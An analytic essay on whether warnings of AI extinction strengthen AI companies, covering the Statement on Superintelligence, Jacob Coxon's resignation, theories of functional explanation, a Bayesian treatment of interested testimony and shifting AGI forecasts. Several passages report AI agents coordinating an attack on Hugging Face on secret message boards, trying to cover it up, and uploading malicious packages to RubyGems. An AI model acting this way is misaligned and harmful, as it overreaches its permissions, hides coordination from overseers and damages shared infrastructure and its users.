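Many of the people who warn of extinction want governments to stop the companies' main project. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky demands that governments shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs. He would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods become more efficient. He allows no exceptions for governments or armies. Konstantinou adds that Yudkowsky would have a rogue data centre destroyed if necessary, even at the risk of war with a nuclear state.

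MIRI has since turned the demand into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not experts in international law. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call their measures first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative. They are firmer about the goal. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

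The Statement on Superintelligence has far more supporters and a more modest demand. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg ran *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

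Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates, among them the economist Daron Acemoğlu. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the pope on AI; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures. Hardin's long list of prominent names includes no head of a leading AI company, although three such heads had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no specific demands.

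The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text permits both readings because the prohibition it proposes would be a ban until the conditions for lifting it were met. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

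The statement would also hurt the companies less than Yudkowsky's plan. They could keep selling their current systems, and Hardin says the signatories want secure innovation through controllable tools for health, energy and education. A ban might even protect the present leaders from competitors hoping to overtake them with better systems. But investors have paid for what these companies are expected to build next, and a company that may never build it is worth much less.

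Calls for a halt are the best answer to the argument that fear gives careful companies a reason to hurry, because companies have no reason to race to build something that nobody is allowed to build. They also weaken the argument about authority, because a halt would take the decision away from the builders. The institute's own poll suggests that worried people don't automatically leave that decision to the companies. It found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. Much of the new power created by a halt would go to governments. Konstantinou points out that as AI needs less computing power, dangerous systems might run in data centres too small to monitor easily,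 and people who thought extinction nearly certain could justify almost any surveillance to find them.

These demands can still work as advertising, because an investor can read a call to ban superintelligence as news that superintelligence is close, and bet that the ban will never come. They also leave the argument about distraction unanswered, and Soares partly supports that argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He advises people who fear superintelligence to say so and not to campaign on job losses, deepfakes or the water that data centres use. He accepts that such problems can be real, but argues that solving them would not stop superintelligence and that time is probably short. This honest advice amounts to asking politicians to put extinction ahead of other harms from AI. Whether that is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is.

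### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an AI model learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this fear was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, executives chose sensible words for the press and expressed their fear in private.

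Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes other parts of Coxon's thread. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He said the remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that nobody should launch the final stage of AI development from "a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use.

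*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Others had made similar sacrifices. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

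Within hours Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to find one. He did not resign. He and Coxon agreed about the danger but seem to have disagreed about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

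Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Musk and Altman soon publicly agreed with the essay.

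This support may explain why so many people noticed. Paddo counts 169 million views for the first post in five days, compared with about 6 million for the 2024 post in which Jan Leike announced he was leaving OpenAI and made a similar complaint about safety. An insider's job does not guarantee a large audience, and paddo credits the first post's reach to the colleagues who confirmed the story. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, also mentions anxiety about the break-in at Hugging Face, data centres and jobs.

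### Who rejected the warning, and why

Some politicians rejected a pause, and others denied the danger. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause impossible because China would not join it. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

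Other objections concerned Coxon himself. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job", but this overlooked his time at OpenAI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, considers Coxon's fear sincere but says that he belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company, and that the movement helped to stage his exit. The exit was partly staged, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. But Anthropic's head of alignment science also gave a probability of extinction, which Coxon's friends could not have arranged unless the head of alignment science was willing.

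Forlini complains that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or specific incidents that a regulator could act on, and named no project that anyone should shut down. This is a fair criticism of Coxon as a whistleblower. But he was mostly testifying to what his colleagues believe, and their public replies are better evidence of that than a screenshot would be, though they are much weaker evidence of whether the belief is right.

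In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon could report his colleagues' state of mind, but sees little reason to think that AI engineers understand war or how the rest of the world works. He says no one from their circle has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence that wanted people gone would manage to kill all of them. Seymour disputes the earlier assumption that AI has goals. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and its "goals" are only regularities that researchers observe in its output. He may be right, but the warnings only require systems to behave as though they had goals, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved that way for long enough to do damage.

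Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits gives a more practical reason for calm. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, he says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, of a kind that better security practice can reduce. He does not predict the future, and he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security firm, is less reassuring, because existing defences assume human attackers, who need sleep, rather than thousands of coordinated agents that don't.

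A good deal of the hostility came from people with a stake in AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to industry-funded political groups or to Andreessen's investment firm. They claimed, among other things, that the warnings were meant to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing this story, so his figures don't measure how common it was. Some of the accounts also had no known link to the industry. But his findings are hard to square with the view that fear of AI helps its makers in general. Investors who want AI left unregulated seem to think that this fear hurts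 them, and they use the critics' own argument against it.

### How a sincere warning could still help a company

Many critics no longer claim that the employees are lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He calls the result "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Marcus, who defends Coxon against attacks on his character, believes that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", and that investors "toss in billions more" every time. He offers no figures, and the products also improved over that decade, which could explain the investment as well.

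Critics and the press disagree about whether Hubinger's post was good for Anthropic. Seymour treats it as an officially approved statement, while Hall says no public relations team would have signed off on it. Anthropic's response fits Hall's view better, since the company spoke of "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in its statement to CBS, as it would if it wanted to calm people down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A buyer might take a one-in-ten chance of extinction as a sign that the product was powerful, or that governments would soon restrict it.

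Anthropic could more plausibly benefit from looking candid. A company whose head of alignment science publicly admits that it has no plan seems more honest than its competitors, and worried engineers may prefer to work there. Paddo makes a sharper point about Amodei, who agreed with Coxon's diagnosis in his essay but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon, the whistleblower, wanted to take the decision out of private hands. Under Amodei's plan, as paddo describes it, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Amodei gave up little by agreeing with Coxon, and he kept control of the company's decisions.

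The sacrifices of people like Coxon therefore answer the charge that those who warn are advertising for money, but the warnings may still work as advertisements. On the argument about hurry, Coxon's account supports the critics. He reports from inside that people who fear the technology build it because they trust nobody else to, which is the same reasoning that O'Sullivan and Grba attribute to the companies. He doesn't address distraction, but nothing he asked for would prevent a government from also regulating surveillance or hiring software.

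### Writers on the left who take the danger seriously

Much of the criticism of AI warnings comes from the left, but the left is divided. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the progressive American magazine The Nation, argues that the reports of AI's destructive power give people reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Futrelle relies on what AI agents did over the summer. A later investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, planned it on secret message boards they had built, and tried to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its own agents, and Meta disclosed one.

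Some of these incidents came out against the companies' wishes. Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and OpenAI then had to acknowledge it. Outside researchers found that the agents had also attacked RubyGems, a widely used code repository, and uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI confirmed the intrusion but insisted that it was "benign". A company that uses danger to advertise its products would not play down such a good example. The argument about authority is also somewhat weaker here, because journalists and independent researchers supplied part of the evidence.

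After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity, and he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Konstantinou, who does not share Yudkowsky's certainty, worries most that alignment will succeed and that powerful systems will do what a handful of executives, investors and generals want. He hopes that people who fear extinction might form a coalition with people who fear for their jobs or the environment. On this view, the risk of extinction and the power of corporations are both reasons to take decisions about AI away from the companies. This partly answers the argument about distraction, though a coalition would still have to decide what to ask for first.

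Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that executives who warn of extinction from AI gain no claim to be its guardians. If they don't believe the warning, nobody should trust them, and if they do, they shouldn't be building the product. Current Affairs also asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. The argument works well against the executives' claim to authority and doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

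This reply works less well against the claim that a careful company has to hurry, since Hubinger or Amodei could answer that OpenAI and others would carry on without Anthropic. But that answer is much less convincing from a company that does not also ask governments to stop everyone, and Amodei's essay did not ask for that.

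## What would show that the idea keeps AI builders in power

Critics and existential-risk researchers have argued mostly about whether AI builders gain from talk of extinction. The charge that the idea of existential risk keeps builders in power goes further, usually implying that the idea survives partly because it serves them. Sociologists and philosophers have debated claims of this kind for decades, and their debate helps show what a critic would have to prove.

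### Effects that nobody intends

In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton wanted his colleagues to stop confusing people's motives with the effects of what they do. He called an effect that helps a group a "manifest function" if its members intended it, and a "latent function" if nobody intended or recognised it. One of his examples is the Hopi ceremony for rain. The ceremony does not produce rain, and outsiders often attribute its survival to superstition. Merton suggested asking what else it does, and answered that it brings scattered members of the group together and strengthens their sense of belonging.

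Merton wrote that motives and functions "vary independently". AI builders could therefore profit from fear that none of them set out to create, and a benefit to their companies is no sign that Coxon or Hubinger is lying. Merton also cautioned against concluding too quickly that a practice which fails at its stated purpose must survive through "manipulation by powerful subgroups".

Under his definition, a critic must say whom the effect helps, which is hard because AI builders compete with one another. A reputation for candour might help Anthropic hire engineers who would otherwise have joined OpenAI. The idea might keep the whole group in charge of AI, keep one company ahead of the others, or keep particular executives in their jobs. Evidence for one of these effects can be evidence against another, as when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman while the company was thriving.

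### Explaining an idea by its benefits

A functional explanation accounts for something by the benefits it brings. This can seem to reverse cause and effect, since causes usually come first and the benefits come after the thing they are meant to explain. Rain benefits umbrella makers, for example, but that isn't why it rains. Functional explanations work in biology because natural selection connects a trait's benefit to its survival. Long necks help giraffes feed, and giraffes have them because ancestors with longer necks left more offspring.

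Marxists have long explained ideas in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx held that ideas arise for many reasons, but that the ones that "stick" in a class-divided society do so because they hide or justify its flaws to the dominant class's advantage. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended such explanations. The social theorist Jon Elster, who had also worked sympathetically on Marx, thought most of them were worthless.

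Cohen's defence was that people can know why something exists before they know how it came about. In a passage quoted in the University of Wisconsin seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), he gave the example that someone may correctly say the giraffe's long neck developed because it was useful, without knowing how its usefulness led to it. To test such a claim, Cohen would look at parallel cases. If fear of AI survives because it serves AI builders, it should flourish where it serves them and fade elsewhere.

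Elster objected in *Reply to comments* (1983) that this would let researchers "dispense with knowledge of the mechanism altogether". He accepted functional explanations where something works like natural selection. For example, competition removes unprofitable firms, so habits that raise profits spread even if no manager understands why they work. He thought that without such a mechanism, showing that something has a benefit does not explain it. Schwartz argues in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (1993) that Elster's demand for mechanisms gives functional explanation a better foundation than Cohen's theory does.

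Proof that warnings make AI companies richer would not by itself explain why people keep giving them. We would also need to show that the companies' gains somehow lead people to repeat the warnings. An instructor makes a similar point in the University of Wisconsin notes. A student mentioned a study that found that children who ate breakfast did better at school, and the instructor replied that this was a claim about what breakfast does. To explain why the children ate breakfast, a researcher would have to show that doing well at school somehow led them to eat it.

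Elster's demand is more useful here than Cohen's comparison of parallel cases, because there is an obvious rival explanation for the spread of fear about AI. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Duncan (2026), who thinks the danger of extinction is wildly exaggerated, says that those who predicted it "didn't get more persuasive. The technology got better". Fear of AI, the abilities of AI systems and the wealth of AI companies all grew during the same years, so Cohen's comparison would have trouble showing whether the fear spread because it helped the companies or because the systems improved. Tracing the money, the jobs and the news coverage could show which explanation is right.

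### Three conditions for a proof

A critic who wants to show that the idea of existential risk keeps AI builders in power, and survives because it does, would need to establish three things:

1. The idea benefits AI builders.
2. They would hold less power without it.
3. The benefit helps to keep the idea alive.

A critic would have to show that the idea benefits AI builders on balance, whether through advertising, authority, haste or distraction. A warning that attracts an investor may also attract a regulator, so the critic has to count both effects.

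To show that AI builders would hold less power without the idea, researchers would have to compare the real world with one in which the same companies sold the same systems but nobody mentioned extinction. The companies would still have their chips, engineers, customers and capital. If they would be just as dominant in that world, the warnings benefit them but do not keep them in power. Nobody can observe such a world, but researchers can compare companies whose leaders warn of extinction with similar companies whose leaders don't, or compare the same companies before and after the warnings became prominent.

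For the last condition to hold, the companies' success must help sustain the idea. It could do so through funding, if people who grow rich from AI shares donate to institutes that study extinction. A company with more revenue can also employ more safety researchers, whose papers and posts then spread the idea. Publicity might help too, because reporters pay more attention to a warning from a famous company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two comparable mechanisms in Marx: the ruling class controls the media, and people need stories that justify their position in society. An engineer who is uneasy about building AI might need a story in which careful people have to build it first.

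These paths might explain how the idea became prominent, but none of them can explain where it came from, since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion half a century before OpenAI existed.

Critics who think executives spread the fear deliberately need evidence of that intention, such as internal messages or testimony. If an executive warns of extinction because he expects it to raise the share price, his intention explains the warning, and the critic doesn't need to show any hidden feedback. Critics who say that nobody is plotting do need to show that feedback.

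Elster also noticed that Marxists can cheat by saying that a government which acts against capitalists' interests is protecting capitalism in the long run. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984), he called this "heads I win, tails you lose". Critics of AI companies do something similar when they count both strict and weak rules as victories for the industry. Elster answered that a practice which survives because of its benefits should disappear if it does harm first, before the benefits arrive. Only people who plan ahead will accept a loss now for a gain later. A critic who says that calls to ban superintelligence hurt AI companies today but will secure their position in ten years therefore has to show that somebody planned it.

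### What a proof would say about the danger

Even if a critic met all three conditions, the danger might still be real. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from or why people hold it is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though a dream is a poor reason to believe so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a belief someone holds only because it is consoling may "happen" to be true, even though the way the person came to hold it is faulty.

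It is still fair to ask about motives. Duncan separates two claims that people who warn about AI often make together. The first is that they should be trusted to keep AI safe, and he thinks their past conduct is fair evidence on that, as it would be for any job applicant. The second is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, which he wants to argue on its merits. The division is sensible, but it works less well for listeners who cannot assess the merits. Most voters have never tested an AI system and have to rely partly on what other people tell them, so they have good reason to ask whether those people gain by saying it.

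Testimony from an interested party is weak evidence because the speaker might well have said the same thing if it were false. Probability theory can show how weak. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous. A company that builds it would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. By Bayes' rule, the listener's estimate after hearing the warning should be:

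(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 13%

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous. The company warns about 80 of these and 540 of the 900 safe ones, so only 80 of its 620 warnings, or about 13 per cent, are correct. A witness with nothing to gain might also warn about 80 of the dangerous technologies but only 90 of the safe ones. Of those 170 warnings, 80 are correct, so a warning from this witness raises the estimated chance that a technology is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent.

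| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Disinterested witness | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Company that hides real dangers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7% | 14% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the danger is real. The company that gains from warning is one and a third times as likely to warn if the danger is real, and the disinterested witness is eight times as likely. As long as the company is at all more likely to warn of a real danger than an imaginary one, its warning is weak evidence for the danger and no evidence against it, so a critic who infers from the company's profit that the danger is probably imaginary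 is mistaken. The profit is a reason to keep the estimate close to 10 per cent and to look for better evidence.

The exception, in the last row of the table, would be a company that boasts about imaginary dangers and keeps quiet about real ones for fear of lawsuits or regulation. A warning from such a company would suggest that the danger was imaginary. To use this argument, a critic would have to show that AI companies behave this way. OpenAI's attempt to play down its agents' attack on RubyGems partly fits, but it disclosed the purpose of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the record is mixed.

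Counting warnings can also mislead. If five companies independently gave this kind of warning, the estimate would rise from 10 to about 32 per cent. But companies in the same business have the same incentives, and their executives read each other's statements. If all five would warn whenever one did, the other four warnings would add no evidence, and the estimate would stay at the 13 per cent reached after one.

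Few real witnesses fit into just one row. Employees who resign and give up shares have less to gain than their employers, but they are not complete outsiders. Professors may also have ties to AI companies, though they seem more independent. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies build these ties through joint posts, sponsored doctorates and research grants. A professor with such ties is an interested witness, whether they say AI is dangerous or safe. An investor who stands to lose from regulation is also an interested witness, so their calling extinction a fantasy should lower the estimate only slightly.

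### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a well-known explanation of how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly ones. Instead, some were afraid that he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day, and neither group had to deceive the other or even speak to it.

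The bootleggers' support depends on the details of the rule. They "want to limit competition, not intake", Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), so they would oppose a law against drinking on Sundays. His example was a 1977 law that required every newly built coal-fired power plant in the United States to install expensive smoke-cleaning equipment, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of dirty coal, because the law removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle advised looking for rules that treat existing businesses more gently than new ones.

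Yandle later applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Yandle granted that this request might be altruistic, but thought it also made Altman a "potential bootlegger", since OpenAI could help to write standards that later competitors would have to meet. This is the usual worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says technology companies can "convert public fears into private moats".

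The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private standards to government regulation, makes the same argument about AI safety as a whole. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and applies its argument "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks", so it avoids the genetic fallacy. It argues that large companies would want protection from competition because five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. These figures suggest that the companies had a motive to seek protection, but also that they had not yet obtained much of it.

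The theory fits a licensing law well, because established companies could afford the licence and keep selling, but it does not fit the demand for a halt. Bootleggers could support Sunday closing laws because they ignored those laws themselves, but an AI company can hardly hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Yudkowsky and Soares resemble Baptists who want to stop all drinking, because the halt they demand would also stop the AI companies.

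Companies may also gain more from no rules than from strict ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on the industry's influence, who worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals. Birhane and colleagues looked for methods of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something other than regulation. Companies that relied on fear of extinction to get their way would make different arguments, though the articles can't show how common each method is in the world.

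Yandle's theory explains why a rule lasts, but not why the Baptists held their beliefs. They would have disapproved of drink even if every bootlegger had gone out of business, and the bootleggers spent their money on politicians, not on churches. AI companies, however, pay the salaries of many people who warn about AI. This supports the critics' case by making it more plausible that the companies' success helps to keep the idea of existential risk alive, although somebody would still have to show that it does.

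People look for a hidden function when a practice survives despite repeatedly failing at its stated purpose, as with Merton's rain ceremony. One factual question is therefore whether the predicted dangers have repeatedly failed to arrive while forecasters simply moved the dates or changed the definitions. If so, something other than evidence may be sustaining the idea, and its usefulness to AI builders is one possibility. If the forecasts have held up reasonably well, the evidence may be explanation enough. The other question is whether the warnings have helped AI companies enough that the companies would be weaker without them.

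## Whether the predicted threat keeps being postponed or redefined

Sloane calls AGI "always-in-the-future", and many critics think the same of the catastrophe that might follow it. Forecasters can rescue a failed prediction by moving its date, changing what they predict, or asking for different evidence. Outsiders can check for all three, because people who warn about new technology, including Yudkowsky, have published dates and definitions for more than 25 years.

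Almost all the predicted dates are for when AI will reach some level of ability, not for extinction. Forecasters think disaster might follow after that. If AGI arrives later than predicted, that counts against a forecaster's judgement of the technology, but it has little bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous.

### Dates that moved later, and dates that moved earlier

Yudkowsky has one of the longest records of predicting this threat, and his early predictions were poor. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), and admits that he picked examples that look bad. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought that by default it would kill everyone. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but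 neither technology arrived by then.

Yudkowsky thought at the time that AI was the remedy, so these misses do not show that a threat from AI kept being postponed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wanted a self-improving AI by 2010 so that it would arrive before nanotechnology did. He described 2010 as a target and "not the most likely date". He has since disavowed what he wrote before 2003, although Garfinkel complains that he has never publicly counted the misses against his present confidence. A critic can fairly point out that the source of the danger changed from nanotechnology to AI while the urgency stayed the same.

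The press has more often accused the people behind a newer forecast of postponing doom. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might become superhuman during 2027. The Irish Examiner later reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the forecasters now expected AI to write code on its own in the early 2030s, not in 2027, and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

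The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared two different numbers. When the forecasters published the scenario, 2027 was their mode, the most likely year for AGI. Their median, the date by which they think the chance reaches 50 per cent, was later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less has 2027 as the mode, but still thinks the odds are four to one against it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario appeared and December 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved his from 2031 to 2035. Their forecasts did slip, but by about three and four years rather than seven.

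Then the predicted dates moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company would probably be able to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They did so mainly because METR, a group that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In August, an effect that large had less than a 4 per cent chance under even the most aggressive of their own models. They published the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors.

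Surveys give a broader view, though each asks a slightly different question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, researchers had said 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a panel that moved its date for a similar milestone later, from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was so small that this may have been chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. The institute had not asked for an AGI date before, so it is unknown whether that date has moved, but the panel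 did raise its estimate of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Dates they gave | Change or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Transformative nanotechnology | By 2010 (said in 1999) | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky | AI beyond human level, built by his team | Probably 2008 or 2010 (said in 2001) | Did not happen |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (in 2022), 2047 (in 2023) | Earlier |
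| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2070 (in 2018), 2027 (in 2022), 2028 (in April 2025), end of 2030 (in January 2026) | Earlier, then later |
| Lifland | AGI | 2060 (in 2021), 2031 (in April 2025), 2035 (in January 2026) | Earlier, then later |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 (in November 2026) | Earlier than in August |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (in spring 2026) | No earlier date to compare |

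*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters and finds a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates for AGI earlier, and during 2025 most moved them later. Everyone on the chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The chart is a rough guide, because the forecasters define AGI differently and their forecasts are rounded to four dates. But if people were simply postponing a failed prophecy, nearly all the changes would be to later dates.

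A forecast that always puts AGI ten years away can be honest. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a breakthrough with a 7 per cent chance of coming in any given year would see roughly even odds of it coming within ten years, and so would answer "about ten years" whenever they were asked. But they should slowly lose confidence in the 7 per cent figure as years pass without the breakthrough.

Leaders in the field have more often promised too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, counts four misses among the five forecasts it has settled. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025. Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site picks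 the most attention-grabbing ones. Amodei's forecast was late rather than baseless, since by June 2026 Claude was writing the large majority of Anthropic's new code. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests as a rule of thumb that, over the previous 18 months, whatever company leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

### From AGI to superintelligence

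The existential-risk researchers Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were all writing about machines smarter than people before OpenAI existed. A critic who suspects that such researchers will switch to a more powerful threat as AI nears human level without a catastrophe therefore has the order reversed. The suspicion fits the companies better. OpenAI began with the stated aim of building AGI, and by January 2025, in a passage that Kokotajlo and colleagues quote, Altman said it was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". A company benefits from setting a new goal when the old one is nearly within reach, because investors pay for future progress.

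Forecasters have also added milestones. Kokotajlo and his colleagues began with a "superhuman coder", later switched to a slightly weaker "automated coder", and by November 2026 were writing mainly about a "superhuman AI researcher". They define each term, but anyone checking whether the original prediction has come true must first work out how the newer terms relate to it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed the conditions of their forecasts, announcing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense for people who are asking governments to slow AI down, because readers would learn little about the technology from a forecast that assumed they would succeed. But it also lets them blame a slowdown if AGI is late, and outsiders will have to judge whether there really was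 one.

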